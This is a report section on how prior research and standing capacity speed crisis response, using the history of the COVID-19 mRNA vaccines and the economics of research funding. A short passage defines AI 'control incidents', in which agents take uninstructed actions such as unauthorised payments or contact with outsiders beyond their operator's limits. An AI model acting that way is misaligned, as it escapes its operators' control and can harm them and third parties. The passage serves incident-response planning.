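# Prior research and standing capacity as conditions for a fast crisis response

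## What it means to be ready before a crisis

Being ready for a crisis means having a prepared stock, which is the knowledge, tools, contracts, plans and trained people that exist before the crisis and that responders can use during it. Examples include finished research and factories already under contract. Public health agencies, central banks and private companies all keep some prepared stock.

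Discussions of fast crisis response usually cite two examples. According to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), the first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation. In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened new lending programmes in the middle of a financial panic. Both responses look very fast when measured from the start of the crisis. This section examines the claim that they should be measured from much earlier, because a response that looks fast is often the last stage of slow work done before anyone needed it.

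People who run emergency responses tend to believe that much of the work must be done beforehand. Richard Hatchett, who heads CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a funder of vaccine development), told Devex, a news outlet on international development, that "a lot of the work has to be done in advance" of a new pathogen. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, applied the idea to AI at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He argued that teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring" and are not faster than others. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quoted the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for planning now so that later AI failures do little damage to critical services.

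Practitioners agree that readiness before a crisis makes the response faster. Their agreement is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it is weak evidence that the claim is true, since CEPI raises money for preparedness and Amazon sells the cloud services on which much of the preparatory work is done. If the claim is true, governments should spend a good deal of money between crises on things they may never use. Much of that spending is wasted if funding and urgency during the crisis would work as well.

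### The five parts of a prepared stock

It helps to split the stock into five parts, since each saves time in a different way and each decays for its own reasons.

1. Knowledge is what researchers have already learned about a kind of threat. Vaccine developers in 2020 could draw on earlier work on SARS and MERS, two diseases that related coronaviruses cause.
2. Physical and contractual capacity covers factories, stockpiles and the agreements that give access to them. An example is a "warm" vaccine plant, one that its owner keeps in working order and can turn over to a new product within days.
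3. Plans are decisions made in advance and written down, such as a playbook for the night when a company's passwords leak.
4. People are staff with the right training who can start at once, like the on-call incident team of a cloud-computing firm.
5. General-purpose tools work on threats that nobody had in mind when they were built. Messenger RNA is the familiar case: a platform technology, which developers build once and adapt to a new virus by changing one component.

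These categories overlap. Knowledge and tools are the easiest to confuse, but they differ in how widely they apply. Years of coronavirus research help only if the next virus is a coronavirus or a close relative, whereas a vaccine platform can help against viruses from several families. A contract and a plan may describe the same action, but a contract binds someone else to perform it.

### How readiness saves time

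When the steps of a response follow one another, the total time is their sum:

total time = detection + decision + development + deployment

To respond to a crisis, somebody must detect the threat, somebody with authority must decide to act, a team must develop or adapt a remedy, and the remedy must reach the place where it is needed. The first two steps make up the decision lag, the time from the start of the crisis to the decision to act. The last two make up the delivery lag, the time from that decision to the remedy working. Plans and trained people mostly shorten the decision lag, while factories and tools mostly shorten the delivery lag.

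The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises others on handling security incidents, lost time at every stage of one of its own. In May 2026 it learned that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) draws on accounts from the agency and the researcher who found the keys. Nine of the researcher's notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem from a reporter. The agency had no playbook for this type of incident, so it lost more time writing one during the response. Replacing the keys also took longer than expected because CISA's systems connect to those of many partners. CISA therefore did some of its preparation during the crisis, when delays mattered most. Help Net Security does not report how long any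 of the delays lasted.

The total response time can be shortened in two ways. Work done before the crisis can remove all or most of a step, while emergency funding and relaxed procedures let steps overlap. An expert interviewed by Devex about faster vaccines was referring to this overlap when she described eliminating the "waiting game" in which one stage must finish before the next begins.

The value of prior research or standing capacity depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest possible finish. A step outside that chain has float, the time it can slip without delaying the end. Both are standard project management terms, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) covers them among its best practices for project schedules.

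In an invented case, an unfamiliar chemical gets into a city's water supply. Detecting it takes 6 days, and deciding to treat the water takes 4. Chemists then need 30 days to develop a filter material and 20 days to test it. Engineers need 35 days to refit the treatment works, which they can do without knowing the final material. Once the material has been tested and the works refitted, installation takes 10 days. The table shows how long it takes to get clean water under different arrangements.

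| Arrangement | Days to clean water |
|---|---|
| Every step in sequence, nothing prepared | 105 |
| In sequence, with the filter material already developed | 75 |
| Refit overlaps with development and testing | 70 |
| Overlap, with the refit 15 days shorter | 70 |
| Overlap, with development 15 days shorter | 55 |
| Overlap, with the filter material already developed | 55 |
| Overlap, material already developed, refit 15 days shorter | 40 |

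When the refit runs alongside the chemistry, the laboratory work takes 50 days and the refit 35, so the refit has 15 days of float. A store of spare parts that shortens the refit by 15 days therefore doesn't bring clean water any sooner. Taking the same 15 days off development brings it 15 days sooner, and the two jobs then take equally long. Having the material ready in advance would cut another 30 days from the laboratory work, but clean water would arrive no sooner because the refit would still take 35 days. With development shortened and the material ready, the spare parts would save the full 15 days.

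The value of each part of a country's preparations depends on the state of the others. A country with an excellent vaccine platform can still wait months for glass vials. This makes planning difficult, because planners have to guess which step will be critical in a crisis that has not happened.

The decision lag in the example is 10 days in every arrangement, which is about a tenth of the total time in the slowest and a quarter in the fastest. The lag becomes a larger share of the total as delivery becomes better prepared, because stockpiling filter material does not make a mayor act sooner.

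CEPI has attempted this kind of accounting for real vaccines in joint research with the consultancy McKinsey. It estimates that combining the best practices of all the COVID-19 developers would cut the 326 days to roughly 250 to 300. It says getting to 100 days would require preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, trial networks on standby and reserved factories before a crisis. It would then take about five weeks to adapt a prototype, eight to test it and one to approve it. On these figures, better execution would save 26 to 76 days, and preparation a further 150 to 200.

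This projection is weaker support for readiness than it looks, because CEPI seeks funds for the 100-day goal and the two savings are not fully separate. For the 250-day figure, CEPI already assumes that developers have experience with a related pathogen and a fast platform available, so the baseline includes some readiness. For the 100-day figure, it also assumes that regulators approve the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it provokes an immune response, before trials have shown that it prevents disease. Part of the time saved therefore comes from requiring less evidence for approval. CEPI also starts counting when somebody recognises the pathogen, so its figures exclude the time recognition took.

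### Other reasons why a response may be fast

Readiness has five rivals as an explanation of crisis speed, and the historical evidence has to separate them.

A crisis response can be fast for reasons other than preparation. The most obvious is money. Governments in a crisis spend more than any ordinary budget would allow, and a second laboratory or a few hundred extra staff can shorten a step even when no earlier work has been done. Responders can also save time by overlapping steps. Money often pays for the overlap, but sometimes responders need only permission, as when a regulator lets a developer merge two phases of a trial. They may also finish sooner because standards were lowered, or because the problem was unusually easy and any competent team would have solved it quickly. Finally, they may have been lucky, and the first candidate simply worked. Lucky cases are also more likely to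 be chosen as examples, since nobody presents a prepared but slow response as a model.

Each of these explanations calls for different evidence. To test the money explanation, researchers can compare teams with similar funds but unequal preparation, or look for a well-funded effort that stayed slow because it started from nothing. For overlap, the dated schedule shows whether a step ran alongside another or was missing because the work already existed. Lowered standards are the likelier explanation if the product would have failed the ordinary test, or passed it only much later. Comparing several teams that worked on the same problem controls for its difficulty. Luck is the hardest to rule out, because that requires a count of failures, including those of well-prepared teams.

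CEPI found that the COVID-19 vaccines it studied took between 326 and 706 days. All of them targeted the same virus, so an easy problem cannot explain why some took longer than others, though it might explain why even the slowest took under two years. The comparison does little to rule out luck, because the study covered only vaccines that a stringent regulator or the World Health Organization had cleared by October 2021. It left out candidates that failed, however well their developers had prepared.

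Relaxed procedure and readiness can together explain a faster response. CEPI notes that regulators allowed laboratory and animal studies to run at the same time as human trials because earlier data were available from the same vaccine platforms. The weeks saved by overlapping these steps therefore depended on both the change in procedure and the prior research.

In the water example, having the filter material in advance saves 30 days compared with the fully sequential response, but 15 days if the overlap is already in place. Both figures are correct, so there is no single answer to what share of the speed came from readiness. It is better to ask the narrower question of how long the response would have taken without this piece of the stock, with the same money, rules and problem. For the city with overlapping work, the answer is 70 days instead of 55.

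### Terms for an AI emergency

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, a status it usually loses within a year. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot withdraw it, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. Publishing the weights therefore removes one of the quickest remedies before any crisis begins.

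An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking its own series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or using an account, often for hours and with little human supervision. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the official definition, which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published in October 2026. The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden commands, because the attacker gave the instruction. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders.

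An AI emergency is an event in which the misuse, failure or uninstructed action of an AI system threatens serious harm within hours to weeks. AI emergencies and control incidents overlap only in part. An agent that makes a small forbidden payment has caused a control incident but not an emergency. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the model follows the criminal's instructions, the attack is an emergency but not a control incident.

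US documents since the autumn of 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to make this change. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a so far hypothetical machine that surpasses human intellect in every domain. To avoid confusing the two, this report uses "AI", except in official names and terms that contain "SI".

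The phrase "hours to weeks" matters most for the argument about readiness. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. This is a worry from practitioners, not a measurement, but if they are right, such an emergency may leave no time to develop anything new, and responders will have only the tools, access and authority they held when it began.

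## The research that preceded the COVID-19 vaccines

On 16 March 2020 a volunteer received the first trial dose of a COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna, an American biotechnology company that had never brought a product to market. Chinese scientists had published the genetic sequence of the virus 66 days earlier. Almost everything else in the vaccine was older than the pandemic, and some of the underlying science dated from the 1960s. The older work clearly saved time, but it is harder to establish how much, and whether similar research would do the same against another threat.

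### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene from its DNA into a strand of messenger RNA, or mRNA, and then following its instructions. Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a viral protein made in a factory. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for one viral protein, which cells make after taking up the strand. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes this as moving production "from the factory to the body itself". The immune system learns to recognise the protein before it encounters the virus. The strand cannot produce a whole virus, and cells soon break it down.

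For COVID-19 the chosen protein is the spike, which sits on the surface of the virus and helps it enter cells. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, trace the vaccines to four inventions they consider indispensable: chemically modified RNA, a particle to carry it, a stable form of the spike, and the technology for turning RNA into a vaccine that works in people. Each solved a problem that had held the idea back.

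### RNA that the body tolerates, and a way into the cell

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building blocks called nucleosides. Many viruses carry their genes as RNA, so the immune system treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection. According to KFF Health News, early mRNA vaccines failed because the body destroyed the raw RNA before it could take effect.

Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania worked on modified RNA for more than a decade. In 2005 they showed that RNA with modified nucleosides no longer set off a strong inflammatory reaction. In 2008 they reported that replacing one nucleoside, uridine, with pseudouridine, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement, also made the RNA more stable and led cells to make more protein from it. Moderna's vaccine uses a close chemical relative of pseudouridine in place of every uridine.

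Even RNA that the body tolerates has to get inside a cell. RNA is fragile, and its negative charge makes it difficult to cross the cell membrane. The remedy is a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny ball of fats that encloses and protects the RNA. Lalani and colleagues trace the nanoparticle to liposomes, hollow bubbles of fat that researchers discovered in the 1960s and first combined with mRNA in 1978. They credit its later development to Pieter Cullis's group at the University of British Columbia, which received substantial funding from the Canadian government. To make the particles, Moderna mixes the RNA with four kinds of fat in a mild acid. One of the fats has a positive charge in acid, so it binds the RNA, and it loses most of that charge when the mixture is neutral again.

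Researchers also had to show that modified RNA inside such a particle could be manufactured and would work as a vaccine. An enzyme makes the RNA by copying a DNA template in a vessel, so the factory doesn't have to grow the virus. Researchers tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, but the first human trial came 20 years later. It tested a rabies vaccine from the German company CureVac, which had funding from the US Department of Defense. Moderna followed with a trial of an influenza vaccine in 2015. Boston Magazine reports that by the end of 2019, Moderna's early human results were so encouraging that its chief executive was about to announce a larger vaccine programme.

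### From a failed vaccine to the spike design

The design of the spike protein goes back to a vaccine that harmed children. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a common cause of serious lung infection in infants. In 1966 researchers developed an RSV vaccine by inactivating the virus with formalin, a standard method, but it gave no protection. Two infants died, and *The Optimal Concentration of Formaldehyde is Key to Stabilizing the Pre-Fusion Conformation* puts the rate of hospital admission among vaccinated children at 16 times that of the control group.

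Much of the later explanation concerns the shape of the fusion protein, which RSV uses to enter cells. The protein is compact before the virus fuses with a cell, then snaps into a longer shape during fusion and stays that way. Some antibody binding sites exist only on the compact, prefusion shape, and the most potent antibodies attach to those sites. *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* gives the difference in potency as 10- to 100-fold. A vaccine containing the longer, postfusion protein therefore causes the immune system to make many antibodies that bind the virus without stopping it.

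Barney Graham, who began this line of research at Vanderbilt University and moved to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2000, led much of the work on RSV. Researchers identified the virus's prefusion protein in 2013. Killikelly, Kanekiyo and Graham (2016) examined the old vaccine in *Pre-fusion F is absent on the surface of formalin-inactivated respiratory syncytial virus* and found mostly the postfusion shape on its surface, whereas live virus displayed both. Virologists had needed almost half a century and new methods of imaging proteins to explain the 1966 failure, and the explanation came after the discovery that made a better design possible.

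The coronavirus spike is a spring-loaded protein of the same general type. In 2016 researchers worked out the prefusion structure of the spike of HKU1, a coronavirus that infects humans. Pallesen, Wang and colleagues then found a way to hold the spike of the MERS virus in that shape, reported in *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (2017). They replaced two neighbouring amino acids, the units of a protein, with prolines, which are unusually rigid and keep the spike from straightening out at that point. The altered spike was easier to produce in quantity and provoked strong antibody responses.

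The same change later worked on the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. *Cavity-Filling Mutations as a Strategy to Stabilize Prefusion Viral Fusion Proteins* reports that the altered spike withstands temperatures about 10°C higher than the natural one does, and that cultured cells produce three to five times as much of it.

### From the sequence to the first dose

In early January 2020, before he knew which virus was causing pneumonia in Wuhan, Graham emailed Moderna's chief executive. "If it's a coronavirus, we know what to do," he wrote, according to Boston Magazine.

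The table takes Moderna's dates from the fact-checking service Gigafact and the laboratory dates from Graham's slides on TechNet-21, a website for immunisation specialists. Accounts differ by a day on when the sequence appeared, and the count here starts on 10 January.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence |
| 13 January | 3 | Moderna finalises the design of the vaccine |
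| 31 January | 21 | NIH researchers make the spike protein |
| 3 February | 24 | University of Texas researchers solve the structure of the spike |
| 7 February | 28 | Moderna completes the first batch for human use |
| 18 February | 39 | NIH researchers confirm an immune response in mice |
| 24 February | 45 | Moderna ships the batch for the trial |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |

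Moderna settled the vaccine's design three weeks before anybody had seen the structure of the new virus's spike protein, and it finished a batch for human use eleven days before the mouse results were in. (Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020), a notice about the NIH scientist who led the laboratory work, puts the mouse results two days earlier, which would make the gap nine days.) A developer would normally want both the structure and the mouse results before paying for a batch.

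Work on SARS and MERS had already pointed to the spike as the viral protein to target, and a way to stabilise it was already known. Within a day of the new virus's sequence being published, the researchers had used a computer to put the two prolines into the corresponding positions of its spike, with no experiment to check that they would work there. Moderna already had its RNA chemistry, lipids and production process.

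The researchers still did the mouse studies, but alongside manufacturing. The two steps overlapped, as in the water example, and a company with enough money could have overlapped them without any prior research. That would have been much riskier, though, because the company would have been manufacturing a design that was only a guess. The MERS results gave Moderna a reason to expect that the mice would respond.

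Because an RSV vaccine had made infections worse in the 1960s, the NIH team also checked whether the new vaccine could do the same. The team gave some mice doses too small to protect them fully and found no signs of worse infection.

The 63 days after the design was finished went to making the batch (25), preparing it for shipping (17) and starting the trial (21). The structure of the spike and the mouse results both arrived well before the first dose. Having them sooner would probably not have brought the trial forward, because its start date by then depended on work in the factory and the clinic. Even perfect prior knowledge could have saved at most three more days at the start.

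Money explains little about the speed of the first three days, since altering a sequence on a computer costs very little and the large government contracts came later. It explains more about what followed the first dose. Getting from the sequence to that dose took about a fifth of the time to authorisation in December 2020, and trials and manufacturing took up the rest.

People at the time were not certain that mRNA vaccines would be fast to develop. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from the weeks before the first dose, expected Moderna's trial to start by the end of April. It also warned that mRNA vaccines might need more time for quality standards and safety evaluation, because none had yet reached the market.

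### Why only the sequence had to change

To target a different virus, Moderna changes the order of the nucleosides in its vaccine's RNA strand. The fats, the enzyme, the purification steps and the chemistry of the nucleosides stay the same. mRNA is a platform because none of these depends much on which protein the strand encodes.

Older methods don't provide a platform that can be reused for new viruses. Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021), in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, explain that developers who use whole viruses or purified proteins must work out how to produce, purify and quality-control each new one. They say this is why mRNA vaccines entered development months earlier. Viral vectors, which are harmless viruses that carry a gene from the dangerous one into the cell, also work as a platform. Their developers had already made MERS vaccines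 and given them to volunteers when MERS faded and further trials became impossible, and the work went unused until 2020.

The developers relied on knowledge of their target as well as on the mRNA platform. An mRNA vaccine will deliver whatever protein its designers choose, even a useless one, and RNA encoding a postfusion spike would have reached the cells just as efficiently. The sequence could be changed so quickly in January 2020 because of earlier work that followed what Graham and Corbett call the prototype pathogen approach. Researchers study one member of a virus family closely in the hope that the results will apply to its relatives. Their prototype was MERS. They had encoded the stabilised MERS spike in Moderna's RNA and protected mice from an otherwise lethal infection, so they could repeat the procedure when a related virus appeared. If the virus had come from an unfamiliar family,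 Moderna would still have had its production process but would not have known which sequence to encode.

The spike design itself may not have saved much time. *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation* notes one exception among the approved spike-based vaccines, which uses a chimpanzee adenovirus as its vector and the natural spike, without the two prolines. Moderna could presumably have used the natural spike in January 2020 and lost no time, though the protein would have been less stable and the vaccine perhaps weaker. The two vaccines differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to show whether the design made the vaccine more effective. On this reading, the years of work from RSV to MERS improved the odds of a good vaccine more than they sped up its development.

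The case for the platform as a source of speed is stronger, and one comparison of companies supports it. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) uses publications, patents and clinical trials to compare a Japanese company that failed to develop a vaccine quickly with Moderna and BioNTech, the German company that developed the other successful mRNA vaccine with Pfizer. The two fast companies had already spent years researching the technology and testing it in trials against other diseases. This is the right sort of evidence because all three companies faced the same virus. But the comparison includes only one slow company, which Okuyama chose knowing the outcome, and he also partly credits government support.

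### What the research cost

Two studies have estimated the cost of the American part of this research, and their totals differ by a factor of about fifty because they counted different things.

Lalani and colleagues worked back from the finished vaccines. They assembled 121 patents on the four inventions and a list of 205 researchers, most of them inventors on those patents. They then traced the researchers' papers to 2,676 NIH grants. Two authors independently scored every grant, giving one point if its lead investigator was on the list and another if its title or abstract mentioned one of the inventions or COVID-19. After rereading the abstracts of the grants that earned both points, they classed 34 grants as directly related to the vaccines. They also included contracts from the Department of Defense and from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds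 medical products for public health emergencies.

By this count, the US government spent $337 million (in 2022 dollars) before the pandemic, from 1985 to 2019. BARDA contributed $148 million, all of it for a Moderna vaccine against the mosquito-borne Zika virus. NIH contributed $116 million and the Department of Defense $72 million. By March 2022, the total had reached $31.9 billion.

The earlier spending is thus about 1% of the total. That share makes prior research look more cost-effective than it was, because $29.2 billion of the total bought doses. The government spent $2.4 billion on research and development during the pandemic, so the earlier $337 million was about an eighth of its research and development money. The $337 million also excludes what companies, foundations and other countries paid, including Canada's support for the lipid nanoparticle and Germany's for the founders of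 BioNTech.

Kiszewski and colleagues picked ten technologies, from inactivated viruses to mRNA, used by the 165 candidate COVID-19 vaccines that the World Health Organization listed in July 2020. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found 51,530 papers on these technologies, of which 8,420 acknowledged NIH funding. They matched each NIH-funded paper to a year of the grant behind it, removed duplicates and added up the full cost of those grant years. The total for 2000 to 2019 was $17.2 billion in 2018 dollars.

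Most of the gap arises because the two studies cover different ranges of research. Research on vaccines made from synthetic proteins accounts for $9.7 billion of the spending that Kiszewski and colleagues found, though their categories overlap. Their figure for mRNA vaccines is $943 million. That is still about eight times the $116 million of NIH money that Lalani and colleagues found, largely because the studies count grants differently. Kiszewski and colleagues include a year of a grant if at least one relevant paper acknowledges it, even if the grant also paid for unrelated work. Lalani and colleagues include a grant only if the grant itself concerns one of the four inventions. They say their figure is probably an underestimate, and they found another $5.9 billion in grants indirectly connected to the inventions.

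The larger figure is probably more useful for deciding what to fund before the next crisis. Nobody in 2005 knew that mRNA would be the technology to back, so a government that wanted to have it in 2020 had to pay for several others as well. The smaller figure covers only the technology that succeeded. Neither figure measures the number of days saved, and both teams were also making a case about what the public should get for its money in prices and access.

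Kiszewski and colleagues also looked at research on particular threats and found much less funding there. Over the twenty years, NIH spent $767 million on published research into coronavirus vaccines, $639 million on Ebola and $555 million on Zika. Funding rose and fell with public attention. Coronavirus funding peaked in 2005, after SARS, and fell until 2013. It peaked again in 2015, after MERS, and then dropped quickly, although the World Health Organization named coronaviruses a pandemic risk in 2016. Funding was already falling when the two-proline paper came out in 2017. Without the 2012 MERS outbreak, COVID-19 vaccine developers might have had no stabilised spike to copy.

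Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that growing scrutiny of NIH grants for RNA vaccine research could threaten decades of progress.

### The comparison with HIV

Prior research alone is not enough to produce a vaccine, as HIV shows. NIH spent $9.2 billion on published HIV vaccine research between 2000 and 2019, twelve times what it spent on coronavirus vaccines, but Kiszewski and colleagues noted in 2021 that decades of work had not led to a single approved product. A shortage of research cannot explain why there are vaccines against COVID-19 but not HIV, and research on the two also shared several techniques.

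The likelier explanation is that HIV is a harder problem. It mutates very fast and inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Almost nobody clears it without treatment, so vaccine designers have no successful natural response to imitate, whereas most people recover from COVID-19. The HIV record suggests that an easier problem, one of the rival explanations for a fast response, partly explains the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines. The earlier coronavirus research was so useful partly because a good antibody response could stop the virus.

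Some of the money spent on HIV research paid for work that failed against HIV but helped against another virus. *Structure-guided covalent stabilization of coronavirus spike glycoprotein trimers in the closed conformation* places the stabilised spike in a line of similar work on influenza, HIV and RSV, in which researchers learned to lock one viral protein after another into its prefusion shape. This overlap makes the cost of developing the COVID-19 vaccines even harder to calculate, because part of the HIV budget could arguably be included.

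A large literature also does not show that a technology is ready. Kiszewski and colleagues estimated the maturity of seven of the newer technologies from the growth of published papers. In their model, research on a technology grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off, and the technology becomes established when growth slows most sharply. Earlier studies of drugs had found that few products won approval before that point. DNA vaccines and viral vectors had passed it before 2010. mRNA produced the fastest vaccines, although the researchers could not yet identify the point for mRNA with any confidence.

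In the university announcement *COVID-19 vaccines built on $17 billion in NIH funding*, Henrichs quotes Fred Ledley, who directs the Bentley University centre that did the study, crediting the speed to "a tool kit of established technologies". His team's results fit that description better for viral vectors than for mRNA. The paper suggests that mRNA was just reaching maturity, and that vaccines are less technically demanding than many drugs because cells need to make the protein only briefly. This explanation may be right, but it was made after the result was known. A planner who had used the model in 2019 to choose one platform would have had reason to choose one other than mRNA.

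Luck is harder to dismiss than it seems from the HIV comparison. Kiszewski and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that as many as 94% of vaccines entering development failed, and that successful ones took an average of 10.7 years from animal studies to approval. The two mRNA vaccines that worked at the first attempt are closer to one success than to two, so they are weaker evidence for preparation than they look against that record. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports efficacies of 95% for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 94.1% for Moderna's, and both consist of RNA for the same two-proline spike inside lipid nanoparticles. If the spike had been a poor target, both would have failed, and the earlier research would only have brought the failure sooner.

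## The value of research done before anyone knows its use

When Pallesen and colleagues stabilised the MERS spike protein in 2017, they could not know that vaccine developers would copy the change three years later. A government that wants such results available in a crisis must fund the research before it knows which results it will need, and it will never need most of them. Since the 1950s, economists have studied why private firms do not fund enough of this research and what a result is worth if it may go unused.

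### Why firms underfund basic research

Basic research seeks knowledge without a fixed practical goal. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued that a firm that pays for such research captures only part of its value to society. He cited Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera as an example. Pasteur accidentally infected a batch of birds with a weak strain, and they fell ill but recovered. To avoid wasting them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, and Pasteur changed the course of his research to find out why. His findings applied to vaccines in general, so their value went far beyond what a poultry firm could have earned by selling them.

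Nelson also argued that society spends too little on basic research. A firm funds research only up to the point where its own return covers the cost. If firms do any basic research, the last dollar they spend on it already pays for itself privately, and the benefit to everyone else is additional. The argument assumes that public and private laboratories do the same research at the same cost. Nelson conceded that they don't, so the argument is suggestive at best.

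*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave a more general account. Research is risky, and firms cannot fully insure against its failure, because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. Research produces information, which others can copy cheaply. Any number of people can use the same information without exhausting it, so society gains most when it is free. But if it is free, nobody earns anything by producing it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they know it, and once they know it they no longer need to pay for it.

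In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does the next inventor, who tests related metals because of the result. No workable patent law could let whoever ran the tests charge all of them. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used only in further research, where their value is hardest to guess.

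Arrow also described an imaginary economy in which this problem of risk would disappear. People there trade contracts to deliver a good only if a particular event occurs, such as wheat if there is good rain. A company could sell vaccine years ahead, for delivery only if a coronavirus pandemic occurred, and use the price to decide how much research to do. Real markets offer almost no such contracts. Nelson's survey *The Economics of Invention* (1959) stressed that inventors respond strongly to the profits they expect. An emergency product may have no customers until the emergency begins.

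This theory predicts that markets will fund too little research, but not how large the shortfall will be. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies review of US support for computing research, acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public subsidy and relied on empirical evidence to conclude that markets alone would fund too little. Nelson himself came to think the theory one-sided, and in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) he objected to explaining universities merely as a remedy for what markets do badly.

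### Research as an option

An option is a right to do something later, without the obligation. The buyer of a call option on a share can buy the share at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, she gains the difference, and if it falls, she loses only what she paid for the option. Since her loss is limited and her gain is not, the option is worth more when the share price is harder to predict.

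Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, applied this reasoning to business. They argued that a project's value includes the choices it opens up. The calculation managers traditionally learn omits this value, because it only checks whether the project's expected income, discounted for time, exceeds its cost. Research is their main example, because a firm can finish it, look at the results and only then decide whether to build a factory. A firm that ignores the value of that choice will do too little research.

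The same theory also gives reasons to wait. Most of the money spent on a specialised factory can't be recovered, so an owner who builds now gives up the chance to learn more first. Uncertainty should therefore lead a firm to explore sooner but delay building. For emergencies, this favours cheap early work on many threats over a large commitment to one. But waiting is worthwhile only if the missing information will arrive in time, and in a pandemic it doesn't arrive until the first people fall ill.

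Dixit and Pindyck also explain why American farmers and copper producers kept operating at a loss in the mid-1980s. Closing would have scattered workers with specialised skills, and reassembling them after a recovery would have been expensive. Similarly, a funder that closes a laboratory studying an out-of-fashion virus saves the salaries but loses the ability to resume the work quickly.

The comparison with finance is imperfect because a share option specifies its holder and terms, whereas the people who need a research result in a crisis may be unable to use it. Nelson warned in 2006 that the owner of a patent on a scientific finding can decide who works with it, and that some owners had denied access to competing researchers. *The changing structure of American innovation* adds that universities often produce knowledge in a form that companies cannot easily turn into products, particularly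 now that large companies do less research of their own.

### Putting a number on it

The emergency value of a line of research in a given year can be written as a sum over possible emergencies:

V = Σ (p × a × m × L) − C

For each emergency, p is the chance that it begins that year, a is the chance that the research applies to it, m is the number of months the research would save, and L is the loss per month of delay. C is the yearly cost of the research.

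The figures below are invented. They describe a programme that studies one family of viruses at a cost of $100 million a year.

| Emergency | Yearly chance (p) | Chance the line applies (a) | Months saved (m) | Loss per month (L) | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional epidemic, same family | 4% | 50% | 2 | $1 billion | $40 million |
| Global pandemic, same family | 0.5% | 40% | 2 | $50 billion | $200 million |
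| Global pandemic, another family | 1% | 2% | 1 | $50 billion | $10 million |

The benefits average $250 million a year, or $150 million after the programme's cost. Yet in about 94 years out of 100 none of these emergencies begins, and the research helps only about once in 45 years. Anyone who reviewed the programme annually would nearly always find that it had not helped in an emergency that year.

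Four-fifths of the benefit comes from the rarest event in the table. If the yearly chance of that pandemic is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, its benefit falls to $40 million, the total falls to $90 million, and the programme loses money. No record is long enough to tell these two probabilities apart, so an advocate and a sceptic could both use the formula honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

The months saved are also easy to overstate. If the research does not shorten the critical path, m is zero and so is the value of the whole row. If two programmes would save the same two months, those months can be counted only once. But the formula can understate the research's value too, because it leaves out all the benefits in ordinary years, such as better treatments for familiar diseases.

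A deeper problem is that the sum covers only the emergencies somebody has thought to list. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from the uncertainty Frank Knight described in the 1920s, where they are not. Nelson wrote in 2006 that neither he nor Arrow had taken such uncertainty seriously enough. In many of the histories he knew, the people involved had never imagined the path technology eventually took, let alone given it a probability. The formula is more useful for finding the assumption a decision depends on than for setting a budget.

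### Many small lines

Against a threat that nobody has listed, a funder can spread its bets. Suppose each line of research has a chance q of being useful against whatever comes. The chance that a line is useless is 1 − q, and if the lines are independent, the chance that all n of them are useless is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one is useful is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

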